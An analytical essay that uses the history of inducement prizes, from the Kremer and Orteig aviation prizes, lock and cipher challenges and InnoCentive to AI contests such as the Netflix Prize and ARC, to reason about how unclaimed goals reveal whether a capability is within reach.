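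Many people tried to win the prize that Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, offered in 1959 for human-powered flight. The aircraft had to fly a figure eight around two markers half a mile apart and clear ten feet at the start and finish. Three postgraduates at Southampton began designing an aircraft in early 1960, and the University of Southampton's *1961* records that it made the world's first human-powered flight the following year. By the end of the decade, a dozen or more projects had been started, according to the *Graduates' and Students' Section* (1969) of the Royal Aeronautical Society's journal. Five single-seat aircraft had taken off and stayed up without outside help, and some flights had exceeded half a mile.

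None of them could manage the distance and the turns together. By 1973 the prize had risen to £50,000 (Hackaday, *Retrotechtacular*, 2015), and still nobody had won it. Paul MacCready, an aeronautical engineer and champion glider pilot in California, began thinking about it seriously in the summer of 1976. He had guaranteed a bank loan of about $100,000 for a relative whose business then failed, and he noticed that the prize was worth about the same amount. He said in an Academy of Achievement interview, *Paul B. MacCready, Ph.D*, that the money was the only reason he took part.

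The winning idea is simple physics. In level flight, lift equals weight, and lift is proportional to the wing's area and to the square of the speed. If a designer triples every dimension of an aircraft without adding weight, the wing has nine times the area and the aircraft can fly at a third of the speed. Drag stays about the same if the shape doesn't change. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so it also falls to about a third. MacCready started from a hang glider with a span of about 30 feet. Enlarged to 90 feet without adding weight, it would need about 0.4 horsepower, which a good athlete can produce for several minutes.

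The difficulty was making something that large without adding weight. An ordinary aircraft has to be much stronger than a normal flight requires, because people die if it breaks. This one would fly at about ten miles an hour and ten feet above the ground, so MacCready could leave out the safety margin. The *Gossamer Condor* had a 96-foot wingspan and weighed 50 to 70 pounds. Its builders used aluminum tubing, piano wire, plastic film and a wheel from a toy truck.

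The earlier teams had worked on a different problem. They built elegant, efficient aircraft with smooth wings because the published analyses held that a human-powered aircraft needed at least 30 times as much lift as drag. Lambie's *Gossamer Condor* (1978), an account by a member of the team, gives the *Condor*'s ratio as about 10, but a low ratio does not matter if the aircraft flies slowly enough. The dozen earlier projects provided less evidence than a dozen independent attempts would have, because most of them shared an assumption about what a good aircraft looked like. This is the shared blind spot from the earlier model, and more teams with the same assumption would probably have failed too.

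MacCready's team needed about ten months of testing and redesign to turn his idea into a winning aircraft. The team had a frame ready for a first test in October 1976, but many attempts had failed by the following spring. The best early flight lasted two and a half minutes, and the course would have taken about nine. The aircraft slid to the ground whenever the pilot tried to turn. The team tried spoilers, a sail, a rear tail and small rudders on the wingtips, and abandoned most of them. They solved the turning problem by twisting the wings in the direction opposite to normal practice, and Bryan Allen, a cyclist and hang-glider pilot, completed the course on August 23, 1977.

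Because the *Condor* was so crude, the team could repair or change it quickly. On one flight, Allen had almost finished the course when the wake of a crop-dusting plane snapped a spar. Lambie judged that they could fix the damage in a few hours. The team also tried a thicker wing, found it no better, and rebuilt and refitted the old one, all in two weeks. A team with a delicate aircraft that took a year or more to build might get only a few such trials. If we measure effort by the number of ideas a team can test, MacCready's one year may have amounted to more than several of the earlier projects combined.

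My best guess is that a well-funded team with the right idea could have won within a few years of the announcement in 1959. The tubing, wire and plastic film were all on sale by then. MacCready's team did use computers to design wings and study stability, which would have taken much longer in 1959. But MacCready recalled that the computer results, though correct, gave the team little insight until someone pushed a balsa model through a swimming pool. A quick win seems more plausible now that the design is known, but nobody at the time knew which idea was right.

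The next prize was won much sooner. A few months after the first win, Kremer offered £100,000 for a human-powered flight across the English Channel, about 22 miles. MacCready suspected that Kremer expected another 18-year wait. MacCready's team built an aerodynamically cleaner version of the same aircraft that needed perhaps a third less power, and Allen flew it across on June 12, 1979, in almost three hours. Anyone judging the difficulty of the Channel flight by the first prize would have greatly overestimated it, because most of those 18 years had gone into finding an approach that the team could now reuse.

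### Engines, money and markets

A prize can go years without anyone trying to win it. Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered $25,000 in 1919 for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Two British pilots crossed the Atlantic nonstop that June, but they flew from Newfoundland to Ireland, a little over half the distance. Nobody attempted the New York to Paris flight during the five years Orteig's offer ran, and he renewed it. Charles Lindbergh won the prize in May 1927 with a flight of more than 33 hours.

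In this case the lack of attempts was informative, because pilots knew about the prize and wanted the fame. They didn't try because few engines in 1919 could reliably run that long while pulling a heavy load of fuel. By the mid-1920s engines were lighter and more reliable, and several crews were preparing at once. The capability was probably absent for much of the eight years, and somebody won soon after it became latent.

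The Ansari X Prize of 1996 took eight years to win, mainly for lack of private money. It offered $10 million to the first nongovernmental team to fly a three-person craft to an altitude of 100 kilometers twice within two weeks. The US government's X-15 rocket plane had carried a pilot above that height in 1963, so the basic science was more than 30 years old when the prize was announced. The 26 teams that entered spent more than $100 million in total. Only Scaled Composites, with money from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, reached space, and it won the prize on October 4, 2004. Insurance covered the purse only until January 1, 2005, so the prize came within three months of expiring unwon.

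The Google Lunar X Prize ended in failure. On September 13, 2007, it offered $20 million to a team that landed a craft on the Moon, moved it at least 500 meters and sent back images and data (*Google Lunar X Prize competition ends without a winner*, 2018). The foundation extended the deadline several times, by more than three years in all, and in January 2018 concluded that none of the five finalists would launch by the March 31 deadline.

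Physics Today's *The demise of the Google Lunar X Prize* (2018) describes what the finalists still lacked. Moon Express and Synergy Moon were waiting for rockets that other companies were still developing. Team Indus and SpaceIL each needed more than $50 million for their missions and had not raised it. Hakuto had booked a place for its rover on Team Indus's lander, so it lost its ride when Team Indus gave up its launch agreement. Only Moon Express was publicly known to have its government's approval to send a payload to the Moon.

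Entering made no financial sense for a team that only wanted the prize. With a cost of $50 million and a prize of $20 million, the contest model's threshold for belief, *c*/(*rw*), is at least 2.5, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The teams had other reasons to go to the Moon. Moon Express's chief executive called the competition "a sweetener" for a business plan that did not depend on it. In its statement ending the contest, XPRIZE said that teams and their parent companies had raised more than $300 million in total.

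More money would not have guaranteed a win. SpaceIL raised the funds, launched in 2019 and crashed on the Moon. Hakuto's parent company, ispace, crashed its first lander in 2023. Firefly Aerospace landed a private craft upright and in working order in March 2025, with NASA as its main customer. So in 2018 the goal was latent at the budget of a national space agency, which could repeat a failed mission, but at best a gamble for a startup with enough money for only one attempt.

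XPRIZE had canceled its genetics competition five years earlier for nearly the opposite reason. The Archon Genomics prize of 2006 offered $10 million to the first team to read the complete DNA of 100 people quickly and accurately, for at most $10,000 each. Hospitals, drug companies and research agencies all wanted cheaper sequencing, and the companies that sold it could earn much more than $10 million. When Diamandis canceled the competition in 2013, he wrote in HuffPost that companies were already sequencing genomes for less than $5,000 each, in a few days or less.

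By then the foundation had made the target harder by setting a limit of $1,000 per genome and choosing 100 people aged 100 or older as the subjects. Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize* reports that only two participants signed up after recruitment began in 2011. They were the sequencing company Ion Torrent and a team from George Church and the Wyss Institute. Most firms apparently preferred selling machines to running a demonstration to the foundation's specification.

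It is not clear that anyone had met the full specification. XPRIZE now says that industry had exceeded the prize's benchmarks by 2013, but Diamandis said at the time only that companies were "moving quickly towards the goals." The rules, as XPRIZE now describes them, allowed one error per million base pairs, or about 3,000 errors in a genome of three billion, and the low cost of sequencing does not show that it was that accurate. The goal may have been already achievable in 2013, or a year or two away. Because the competition never took place, there is no test result to settle the question.

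A dataset that recorded only whether somebody won would treat the lunar and genomics prizes alike, as unclaimed after about ten and seven years respectively. The Kaplan–Meier method also has trouble with them, because it assumes that prizes which drop out of the data were no closer to a win than those that remained. XPRIZE canceled the genomics prize because industry was getting close.

### Locks and ciphers

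Unlike most prize sponsors, the London locksmith Joseph Bramah hoped that nobody would win. His firm displayed a padlock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas (£210) to anyone who could make a tool to pick it. Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith, opened it in 1851. Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021) dates the lock to 1790, the Science Museum Group's *Bramah padlock and key* dates it to 1801, and a representative of the firm later said it was forty years old when Hobbs opened it. The prize therefore took between 40 and 61 years to win.

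Almost nobody had tried in that time. Churchill (2015), in *Spectacles of Security*, found one challenger before Hobbs, an unidentified mechanic who gave up after a week in 1817. Under the simplest model in the previous section, one failed team lowers the chance that a capability is latent from 0.30 to about 0.28. The public had little more evidence than this one failure, but the lock's decades in a shop window had persuaded them that nobody could pick it.

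Hobbs used a method that predated his attempt. In a Bramah lock, the key pushes each of a set of sliders to its own depth so that the barrel can turn. If a picker applies a light turning force to the barrel, one slider usually binds more tightly than the rest, because no lock is perfectly made. The picker pushes that slider until its notch catches, then looks for the next one that binds. A lock with ten sliders and ten depths each has ten billion combinations, but someone who can set the sliders one at a time needs at most a hundred trials.

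Hobbs and Dodd wrote in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) that this method had long been known in England, though people had paid it little attention. Someone had once advertised a service opening Bramah locks that way. The firm responded by cutting false notches in the sliders, and an expert wrote that this gave the lock "perfect security." But the false notches only made the work slower, since a slider binds differently in a false notch than in a true one. Hobbs supplied material for the book and had a reputation to promote, but his success supports its account of the method.

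Therefore, for most or all of the time the lock stood in the window, one very skilled person with special tools could probably have picked it in a few weeks. Churchill says Hobbs spent 51 hours on it, and Bramah's firm counted 16 days, which may be the period over which he worked those hours. Skill mattered a great deal. The firm reported that Hobbs's best workman failed to pick one of its ordinary box locks, and that another man spent his evenings for a year on a cellar-door lock without success.

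Skilled locksmiths had little reason to try before 1851. But Hobbs was in London to represent an American lock company at the Great Exhibition, and embarrassing the best English makers was excellent advertising. He also opened a lock by Chubb, Bramah's main rival, in 25 minutes before witnesses. At least three people had failed to pick Chubb's design between 1824 and 1833, including a convicted housebreaker who worked on it for several weeks. Churchill quotes a note, probably by Charles Chubb, on a poster for another maker's challenge, saying that it was not worth anybody's while to try that maker's locks because people would not buy them.

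A team can also reach the goal by buying enough equipment. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher from 1977, used a key of 56 binary digits, so anyone who tried all 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, would find the right one. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day, but nobody publicly built one. In January 1997 RSA Data Security, which sold competing ciphers and wanted to show that DES was weak, offered $10,000 for the key to a DES message.

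Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet broke the first encrypted message in June 1997, after about five months. In early 1998 another volunteer group broke a new message in 39 days. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 1999 the machine and the volunteers together took 22 hours and 15 minutes.

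The times fell because people applied more computing power to the same method each time. Luck also mattered, since the right key is equally likely to turn up early or late. The 1997 group found it after trying about a quarter of the keys, while the group in early 1998 had to try most of them. In the last contest, the combined system tested about 245 billion keys a second at its peak, fast enough to try every key in under four days. If Diffie and Hellman were right, DES could have been broken for $20 million at any time in the previous 20 years. The lack of a public break reflected how little people had spent on trying, so a company or government agency would have been wrong to treat it as evidence that DES was safe.

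The RSA-129 challenge shows how wrong an estimate of difficulty can be. In August 1977 *Scientific American* published a message encrypted with a new system called RSA and offered $100 to whoever could read it. Doing so meant finding the two prime factors of a 129-digit number. The magazine gave an estimate by Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 a group led by Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors, after about eight months of work by some 600 volunteers with around 1,600 machines.

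Part of the change was technical. The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, a factoring method from the early 1980s, and far cheaper computers connected by the internet. Their work took about 5,000 years of computing at a million instructions per second, the speed of a good minicomputer in 1977. Even with the new method, a contestant in 1977 would have needed thousands of those machines for a year to win $100, so the capability did not exist at any budget a contestant would have considered.

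But the estimate was also far too high by the standards of its own time. The 1978 paper in which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman introduced their system included a formula for the number of steps that the fastest factoring method they knew would need. For a number the size of RSA-129, the formula gives about 600 quadrillion steps. At a million steps a second, one computer would take roughly 20,000 years, and 1,600 such computers would take about 12 years.

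## Studies of many prizes: how often they succeed and whether they change effort

Famous prizes are a poor guide to how often a stated goal turns out to be within reach, because people remember them for making good stories. A long list of goals written down before the outcomes were known would be better. InnoCentive, a website where firms post research problems with rewards, produced such a list. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2006) analyzed 166 problems that 26 firms posted there between June 2001 and January 2005.

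The firms included makers of drugs, chemicals and consumer products. Most had first tried to solve the problems in their own laboratories, some for several years. InnoCentive then advertised the problems to a network that grew to more than 80,000 scientists. On average, the reward was $29,689 and the time allowed was 166 days. For 58% of the problems, a winner had to supply physical proof, such as a chemical or experimental results, while the rest required only a written proposal.

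Outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or 29.5%. On average, 240 people read the full description of a problem and 10 submitted a solution. Winners reported spending 74 hours on their solutions, compared with 36 for other entrants. Of the winners, 72.5% built at least partly on solutions that they or other people had already developed.

In one case, a firm could not interpret tissue damage it had seen in a drug study, and leading toxicologists inside and outside the firm could not help. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography solved the problem within weeks, using methods common in her field.

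### What the solve rate implies about latency

At least 30% of these problems were therefore latent, meaning the right person could solve them with a few weeks' work, even though most of the firms had tried and failed. The written proposals are a partial exception, since nobody had yet shown that they worked. But problems that required physical proof were no less likely to be solved, once Lakhani and colleagues accounted for other differences.

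The 74-hour figure is less reliable than the solve rate. It comes from a survey that about 40 winners answered, and some respondents reported as many as 800 hours. One winner who worked that long would add 20 hours to the average. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) gives 112 hours for winners in a slightly different sample from the same group of entrants.

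The share of latent problems was probably higher than 30%, because the unsolved problems had received little outside effort. Jeppesen and Lakhani report that solved problems drew about 17 submissions each and unsolved ones 7. At 36 hours per submission, outsiders had spent about 250 hours on a typical unsolved problem, or six weeks of full-time work for one person.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many solvable problems the outsiders missed. Firms paid for 75 submissions, so about 9% of the submissions on solved problems won, close to the rate of 0.1 per team in the earlier worked example. If every latent problem had that rate, ten submissions would produce a solution 63% of the time, and a solve rate of 29.5% would mean that about 47% of the problems were latent. The true share could easily differ, because the 9% comes only from problems that somebody solved, and a firm may have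 paid for just the best of several workable answers.

Success also varied a great deal by field:

| Field | Problems posted | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical synthesis | 71 | 22 |
| Formulation | 27 | 8 |
| Analytical chemistry | 16 | 1 |
| Polymers | 13 | 1 |
| Biochemistry | 11 | 0 |
| Biology | 7 | 5 |
| Molecular biology | 7 | 2 |
| All others | 14 | 10 |

Outsiders solved 2 of 40 problems (5%) in analytical chemistry, polymers and biochemistry, and 47 of 126 (37%) in the other fields. The gap is probably too large to be luck, so a starting probability for a new problem should come from the record in its own field, if there is one. Small samples still leave the true rate uncertain. For example, the eleven failures in biochemistry are compatible with a true solve rate of up to about 24%.

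These rates do not apply to problems picked at random, because the firms, like other prize sponsors, chose which problems to post. Jeppesen and Lakhani acknowledge that firms may have picked problems they thought outsiders could solve, or ones that mattered less to their strategy. InnoCentive's staff also helped turn each problem into a short statement with clear criteria for success, which is not possible for many research questions.

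Another difference is that a competent laboratory had already failed to solve most of these problems, which should have lowered the chance that they were latent. An otherwise similar AI milestone that nobody had attempted would be more likely to be latent.

### Solvers from other fields

Lakhani and colleagues asked entrants how far the problem lay from their expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Those who placed it completely outside were about 10% more likely to win. Winners tended to list fewer scientific interests than other entrants, so the typical successful outsider was a specialist in another field.

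Problems were more likely to be solved when the entrants' interests covered more fields. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of fields was associated with a 39% increase in the probability of a solution. After controlling for the number of fields, the number of submissions made no clear difference. People trained in the same field may share a blind spot, which would explain this result. But the causation could also run the other way, since a problem with several possible solutions would attract entrants from several fields.

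Jeppesen and Lakhani's follow-up used the same 166 problems but addressed the first study's problem of self-selection. People who choose to enter a contest far from their own field may be unusually able or confident. The follow-up first modeled which of 12,786 people who had downloaded a problem submitted a solution. It then modeled who won among 320 entrants who had answered the survey, correcting for self-selection.

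Distance still helped slightly, with each step on the scale raising the odds of winning by 3.3%. The evidence was weak because the sample contained only 39 winners and the result was no longer statistically significant without the entrants who had worked in teams. Respondents rated the distance after learning whether they had won, which may have led winners to overstate it. The follow-up also found that women were more likely to win, which it attributes to their exclusion from the core of their professions, but only seven of the winners in the survey were women.

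The crystallographer's success is easier to interpret than these averages. Several toxicologists had failed, which showed that toxicology's methods were not enough but gave almost no evidence about whether methods from other fields would work.

Two of the four people who wrote the first study worked for InnoCentive, although the other two, both academics, designed it and did the analysis. More importantly, neither study had a comparison group, so neither can show how many of the 49 problems the firms would have solved by trying again themselves, or what the winners would have done with their time. Entrants who said they had free time were more likely to win, which suggests that some of the effort came from hours that would otherwise have gone unused.

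### The agricultural shows

It is harder to tell whether a prize makes people do something they would not have done otherwise. The best evidence comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which offered prizes for farm machinery at its annual shows. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) compares records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 with British patents in the same categories.

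A simple comparison would be misleading. If the society offers a prize for reaping machines because reapers are improving quickly, inventors will file many reaper patents that year even if the prize has no effect. Measuring the effect requires prizes whose timing does not depend on how promising the technology looks.

The society created such prizes by accident when it adopted a three-year cycle in 1855 because it had more entries than its engineers could test. It would judge implements for tillage and drainage in one year, machines for cultivating and harvesting crops in the next, and machines for preparing crops and animal feed in the third. From 1856 to 1872, each group's turn depended on the calendar, so Brunt and colleagues could compare patents in the same category between years with and without a prize, after allowing for changes that affected every category at once.

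In those years, each additional medal offered was associated with about 8% more patents in its category, and a gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money raised the number of patents by less than 1%. Brunt and colleagues also did a separate count of patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, since people rarely pay to renew a worthless patent. On this measure, the increases were 18% for any medal and 23% for a gold one, though both estimates became less certain when the model also included prize money.

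The cash prizes were small, averaging about a third of the price of a single machine of the winning type. Manufacturers wanted the society's mark of approval, which they could use in advertising.

Brunt and colleagues tested whether the increase in patents came from inventors switching from one kind of machine to another. They followed people who appeared more than once and found no significant tendency to switch towards categories with prizes. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the shows, perhaps because they learned from the list of prizes where there would be demand.

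However, the estimated effect on patents was indistinguishable from zero over the whole century and from 1853 to 1880. This is puzzling because if the society had tended to favor fast-moving technologies when it was free to choose, the estimates from those longer periods should have been too high. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation worked better because it gave inventors more notice.

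They also mention that the prizes may have changed the dates of patents without adding any inventions. An inventor who knew that harvesting machines would have their turn in two years could hold back a finished design and patent it in time for the show. The fixed schedule makes the comparison fair, but it also makes such delays easy. Adding up patents over whole cycles would remove the effect of delays, but each group of machines had one turn in every cycle, so there would be little left to compare.

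The gold medal estimates also rest on few cases, since the society announced only 16 gold medals in the years the data cover. Showing a machine to a crowd makes it easier to copy, so some of the additional patents may have protected inventions that people would otherwise have kept secret.

Even if the estimated increase of 8% to 16% is correct, most of the work in a category would have happened without the medal. Farm machinery was a busy field, and a prize for something that nobody is working on might have a much larger proportional effect, or none. One contest shows how quickly an open goal can be met in a busy field. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that bound sheaves of grain, tested the entries in the field and withheld the medal because none worked well enough. A year later it awarded the medal to Cyrus McCormick, the American maker of reapers, for an improved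 machine.

### Who works with whom, and on what

Two studies of more recent prizes measured changes in researchers' behavior. In a 2021 dissertation, Sigurdson examined the 2005 Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to a summary by Rethink Priorities, a research group that reviewed the evidence on prizes, Sigurdson compared scientists who took part with similar scientists who did not, in a sample of more than 1,600. In the ten years after the race, participants had 31% more distinct coauthors per year than the comparison group and were more likely to publish with people from other disciplines.

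The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same period. It removes fixed differences between them, such as one group always having been more sociable, but not differences that would have appeared even without the prize. A scientist who joined a race for driverless vehicles in 2005 may already have been planning to move into robotics, a growing field that needed people from several disciplines. An increase in coauthors also doesn't necessarily mean that scientists made more progress.

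DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) quotes an account of the first race, in 2004, for which the agency had expected perhaps half a dozen teams and got more than 100. DARPA counted 195 teams for the 2005 race. A sponsor's guess about how many people are able and willing to try can evidently be wrong by a factor of ten or more, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a neglected task has no potential takers.

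In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) used a far larger sample but studied recognition prizes. They linked 405 scientific prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics on which the winners had worked. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same pace over the previous ten years, as measured by papers, citations and the movement of scientists. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers and attracting 37% more newcomers than the matched ones.

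Here too the comparison may miss something the prize committee could see, because experts might notice that a topic is about to grow quickly before its publication counts show it. The topics that grew most were those where the honored work was recent, which fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that prizes cause growth. Jin and colleagues describe their results as statistical associations and say they did not test for causation. Rethink Priorities nevertheless called them effects and gave them a lot of weight.

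Jin and colleagues also defined topics loosely, counting any subject on which a winner had published at least ten papers. That gives about four topics per award, so many may have had little to do with the achievement the prize honored. Research funding does not seem to explain the growth, but they could check this only for topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

If prizes do cause part of this growth, researchers will move towards a subject once it gains prestige, and subjects without prestige may stay neglected for reasons unrelated to difficulty. But researchers can infer from a recognition prize that a line of work has succeeded, and they have no such evidence about an unattempted milestone.

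### Khan's case against prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan is much more skeptical. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan 2017) studies the Royal Society of Arts, a London society that from 1754 published lists of inventions, crops and artworks for which it would pay. By 1782 it had offered 5,932 of these rewards, called premiums, and had paid only about a third as many. In the early 1760s the society offered an average of £12,862 in premiums a year while its income was £4,083, so it could not have paid them all if every one had been won.

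The society's payment rate of one-third is similar to InnoCentive's solve rate, but the two are not comparable because the society often repeated an unclaimed premium in later years and Khan's total includes each repeat. If every unpaid premium had appeared on three lists before the society dropped it, the society would have paid for about 60% of its distinct goals.

The share paid out also varied by field. The society paid 52% of the sums it offered in the fine arts, 46% in mechanics and 9% in chemistry. A premium for a chemical process can usually be paid only if someone finds a process that works, whereas a prize for the best drawing can go to any good entry.

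Khan's examples of unclaimed premiums are useful because they show how many different things an unclaimed prize can mean:

- The society wanted saltpeter, an ingredient of gunpowder, from English producers. The climate was unsuitable and the materials cost too much.
- It offered £10 for marbled paper in 1760. Potential applicants complained that this was negligible compared with what the paper was worth commercially, so the society raised the offer to £100 and made several payments.
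- It asked for a way to catch rats. Several people applied, but they would not describe their methods in enough detail, because they made their living from the secret.
- It offered a gold medal in 1782 for a cheap, portable transit instrument, which astronomers use to time stars as they cross the sky. Nobody claimed the medal before the society dropped it in 1819, although the instrument itself dated from 1690.

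No reasonable reward would have made English saltpeter competitive, but the rat-catchers apparently had what the society wanted and would not sell it at the price it offered. An AI company that keeps quiet about a capability it has is in a similar position.

Payment was not reliable evidence of success either. The society paid for a method of dyeing cloth Turkey red, found that it did not work, renewed the offer and in 1764 paid for another method that also fell short. Henry Trueman Wood, the society's longtime secretary, complained that judges had applied idiosyncratic standards and may have made some awards out of sympathy or friendship. In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan adds that social standing affected rewards. Humphry Davy and George Stephenson both developed a safety lamp for miners, but the well-connected Davy received £2,000 while Stephenson, who had little education, received 100 guineas.

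The society refused for many years to reward patented inventions, so an inventor had to choose between a premium and a patent. Khan's main finding, from a sample of about 2,500 awards and from patent records, is that people with commercially valuable inventions generally chose the patent. Few of the Industrial Revolution's famous inventors won premiums. In 1795 the society was still offering premiums for spinning wheels, decades after machines had taken over the work. The society eventually lost faith in its prizes and lobbied for a stronger patent system instead.

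A prize's failure is weak evidence that the goal is out of reach if the most capable people stayed away or did not trust the sponsor. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences offered a prize for making soda from salt. Nicolas Leblanc found a process that worked, but he never received the money, and the revolutionary government seized his factory. Khan argues that each broken promise of this kind makes the next offer less attractive. The long dispute over the longitude reward may have had the same effect.

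*Inventing Prizes* examines samples from Britain, France and the United States, including famous inventors and entrants at industrial exhibitions. It concludes that committees are generally bad at rewarding innovation, and warns that popular accounts of historical prizes are often wrong.

### Replies to Khan

The prize rules partly explain why Khan disagrees with Brunt and colleagues. The agricultural society accepted machines that were already patented. An inventor could win a medal and still profit from the patent, so manufacturers with valuable machines had no reason to stay away. Rethink Priorities similarly notes that modern prizes usually add to market rewards instead of replacing them. The same is true of AI benchmarks, because a company with the top score can still sell its model.

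Khan answers that if winners collect both a prize and market profits, society pays them twice, and the losing entrants have spent time and money for nothing. Rethink Priorities replies that losers may learn something useful or sell what they have made, and that some goals, such as drugs for diseases of poor countries, have no adequate market. This dispute is about whether prizes are good policy, but the duplicated effort is valuable to someone who wants to know whether a goal is reachable.

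It is also unclear how much the society's record shows about causation. Most of the period's great inventions came from people who did not seek its premiums, but that does not show how the premiums affected the smaller inventions it paid for. Finding out would require comparing similar inventions with and without a premium on offer, which the rotation of categories let Brunt and colleagues do.

Rethink Priorities found only one study, by Brunt and colleagues, that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation. The reviewers trusted it enough to believe that the effect was positive, but doubted that much could be learned about modern technology from Victorian farm machinery. So there is little causal evidence on whether large modern prizes work. The reviewers concluded that prizes are worth considering when the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not, or when the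 market offers too little reward, and advised against using them indiscriminately.

### How much private money prizes draw in

There are more figures for how much entrants spend. Rethink Priorities collected examples in which private spending was between 2 and 50 times the purse. Its best guess for an average inducement prize of at least $100,000 was 2 to 10 times, with 80% confidence. In one example, a NASA-sponsored lunar lander contest, a $2 million purse led to about $20 million of investment.

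The review's examples are not very consistent. One of its sources matches the earlier figure of at least $100 million for the teams' spending on the Ansari X Prize, while another puts it at 40 times the purse, or $400 million. The review also cites Brunt and colleagues as saying that developing a machine cost three times as much as the prize, but in their working paper that figure is for the price of one finished machine, and development would normally cost more.

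Comparing entrants' spending with the purse also leaves out what the sponsor spends on running the contest. According to *Eyes on the Prize*, DARPA estimated that its Grand Challenge cost $22 million, including the $2 million prize. If entrants in such a contest spent 50 times the purse, that would be less than five times the sponsor's total cost. Some entrants would have done part of the work anyway, so the prize added less than their total spending.

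These ratios can help estimate how much effort has gone into an unclaimed prize. A $1 million prize with a normal level of interest may have drawn $2 million to $10 million of work, which is stronger evidence of difficulty than the purse alone. But the ratios come mostly from contests that attracted enough attention to be studied. A prize that nobody entered drew no private money, so it is safer to find out what entrants spent than to multiply the purse by an average.

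## AI prizes and benchmarks: what happened after a target was set

AI contests usually leave a better record of effort than other prizes, because entrants submit programs to a system that scores and logs every attempt. The oldest famous AI prize predates that practice. In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000, through Carnegie Mellon University, for the first program to beat the reigning world chess champion. People had been writing chess programs since the 1950s, so work toward the goal was already under way. Belle's developers at Bell Labs won a smaller prize in 1983 for reaching master level, and Deep Thought's developers won another in 1989 for grandmaster-level play. IBM hired two of Deep Thought's developers, and their next machine, Deep Blue, beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997.

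Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and Deep Blue about 200 million. Much of the 17-year wait was therefore for faster hardware. The prize probably added little to IBM's effort, since the company stood to gain publicity worth far more than the $100,000.

Nobody finished the 142-mile course in DARPA's first desert race for driverless vehicles in March 2004, and the best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and all but one of the 23 finalists got farther than the best had in 2004. The winning team, from Stanford, had not entered the first race. Laser rangefinders and satellite positioning were already on sale in 2004, so the capability was probably already within reach of a strong university group with a year and a half to work on it.

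Netflix offered $1 million in October 2006 for a program that predicted its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Entrants beat Netflix's system within about a week. After a year the best improvement was 8.4%, but the last 1.6 points took until the summer of 2009, when two teams tied at 10.06% and the one that submitted 20 minutes earlier won. Both teams had formed when rivals merged and pooled their models.

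Netflix also had to guard against overfitting, or tuning a system so closely to particular data that its score no longer indicates how it would do on new data. The company split its hidden ratings into two sets, published entrants' scores on the first, and used the second to choose the winner. The runner-up scored slightly higher than the winner on the first set.

### Five years of ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has the most detailed record of any AI target. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule is different in each puzzle, so remembering old answers does not help. People spend about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's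 *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that combined handwritten operations in a huge number of ways. Two later contests offered $100,000 each, and by early 2024 the best score was still about a third. On June 11, 2024, Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million in rewards. The first team to reach 85% would get $600,000.

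Most of the leading entries used the same kind of program search, and few people had worked hard at getting a large language model to solve the puzzles. More than 900 teams and four years of low scores were therefore not strong evidence that the puzzles were beyond AI.

Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety group Redwood Research, did so in June 2024 using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. GPT-4o solved fewer than one puzzle in ten when asked for the answer directly. Greenblatt instead had it write about 8,000 short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the example pairs, and used the ones that got the examples right to produce an answer. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) reports that reaching 50% this way took about six days of work, which included writing prompts with worked examples, finding better ways to describe the grids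 in text, and testing changes on the training puzzles. ARC Prize gives a lower score of 43%, from 2,048 programs per puzzle.

On either figure, a better harness, the second rung of effort, was enough to solve a large share of the puzzles, and one person showed this in a week. The week does not include Greenblatt's recent work on getting another model to reason at the edge of its abilities, experience he thought might help. The prize money does not explain the attempt. Greenblatt started before the public launch, after a colleague challenged him to beat the record, and the main contest's rules excluded GPT-4o because programs had to run without internet access.

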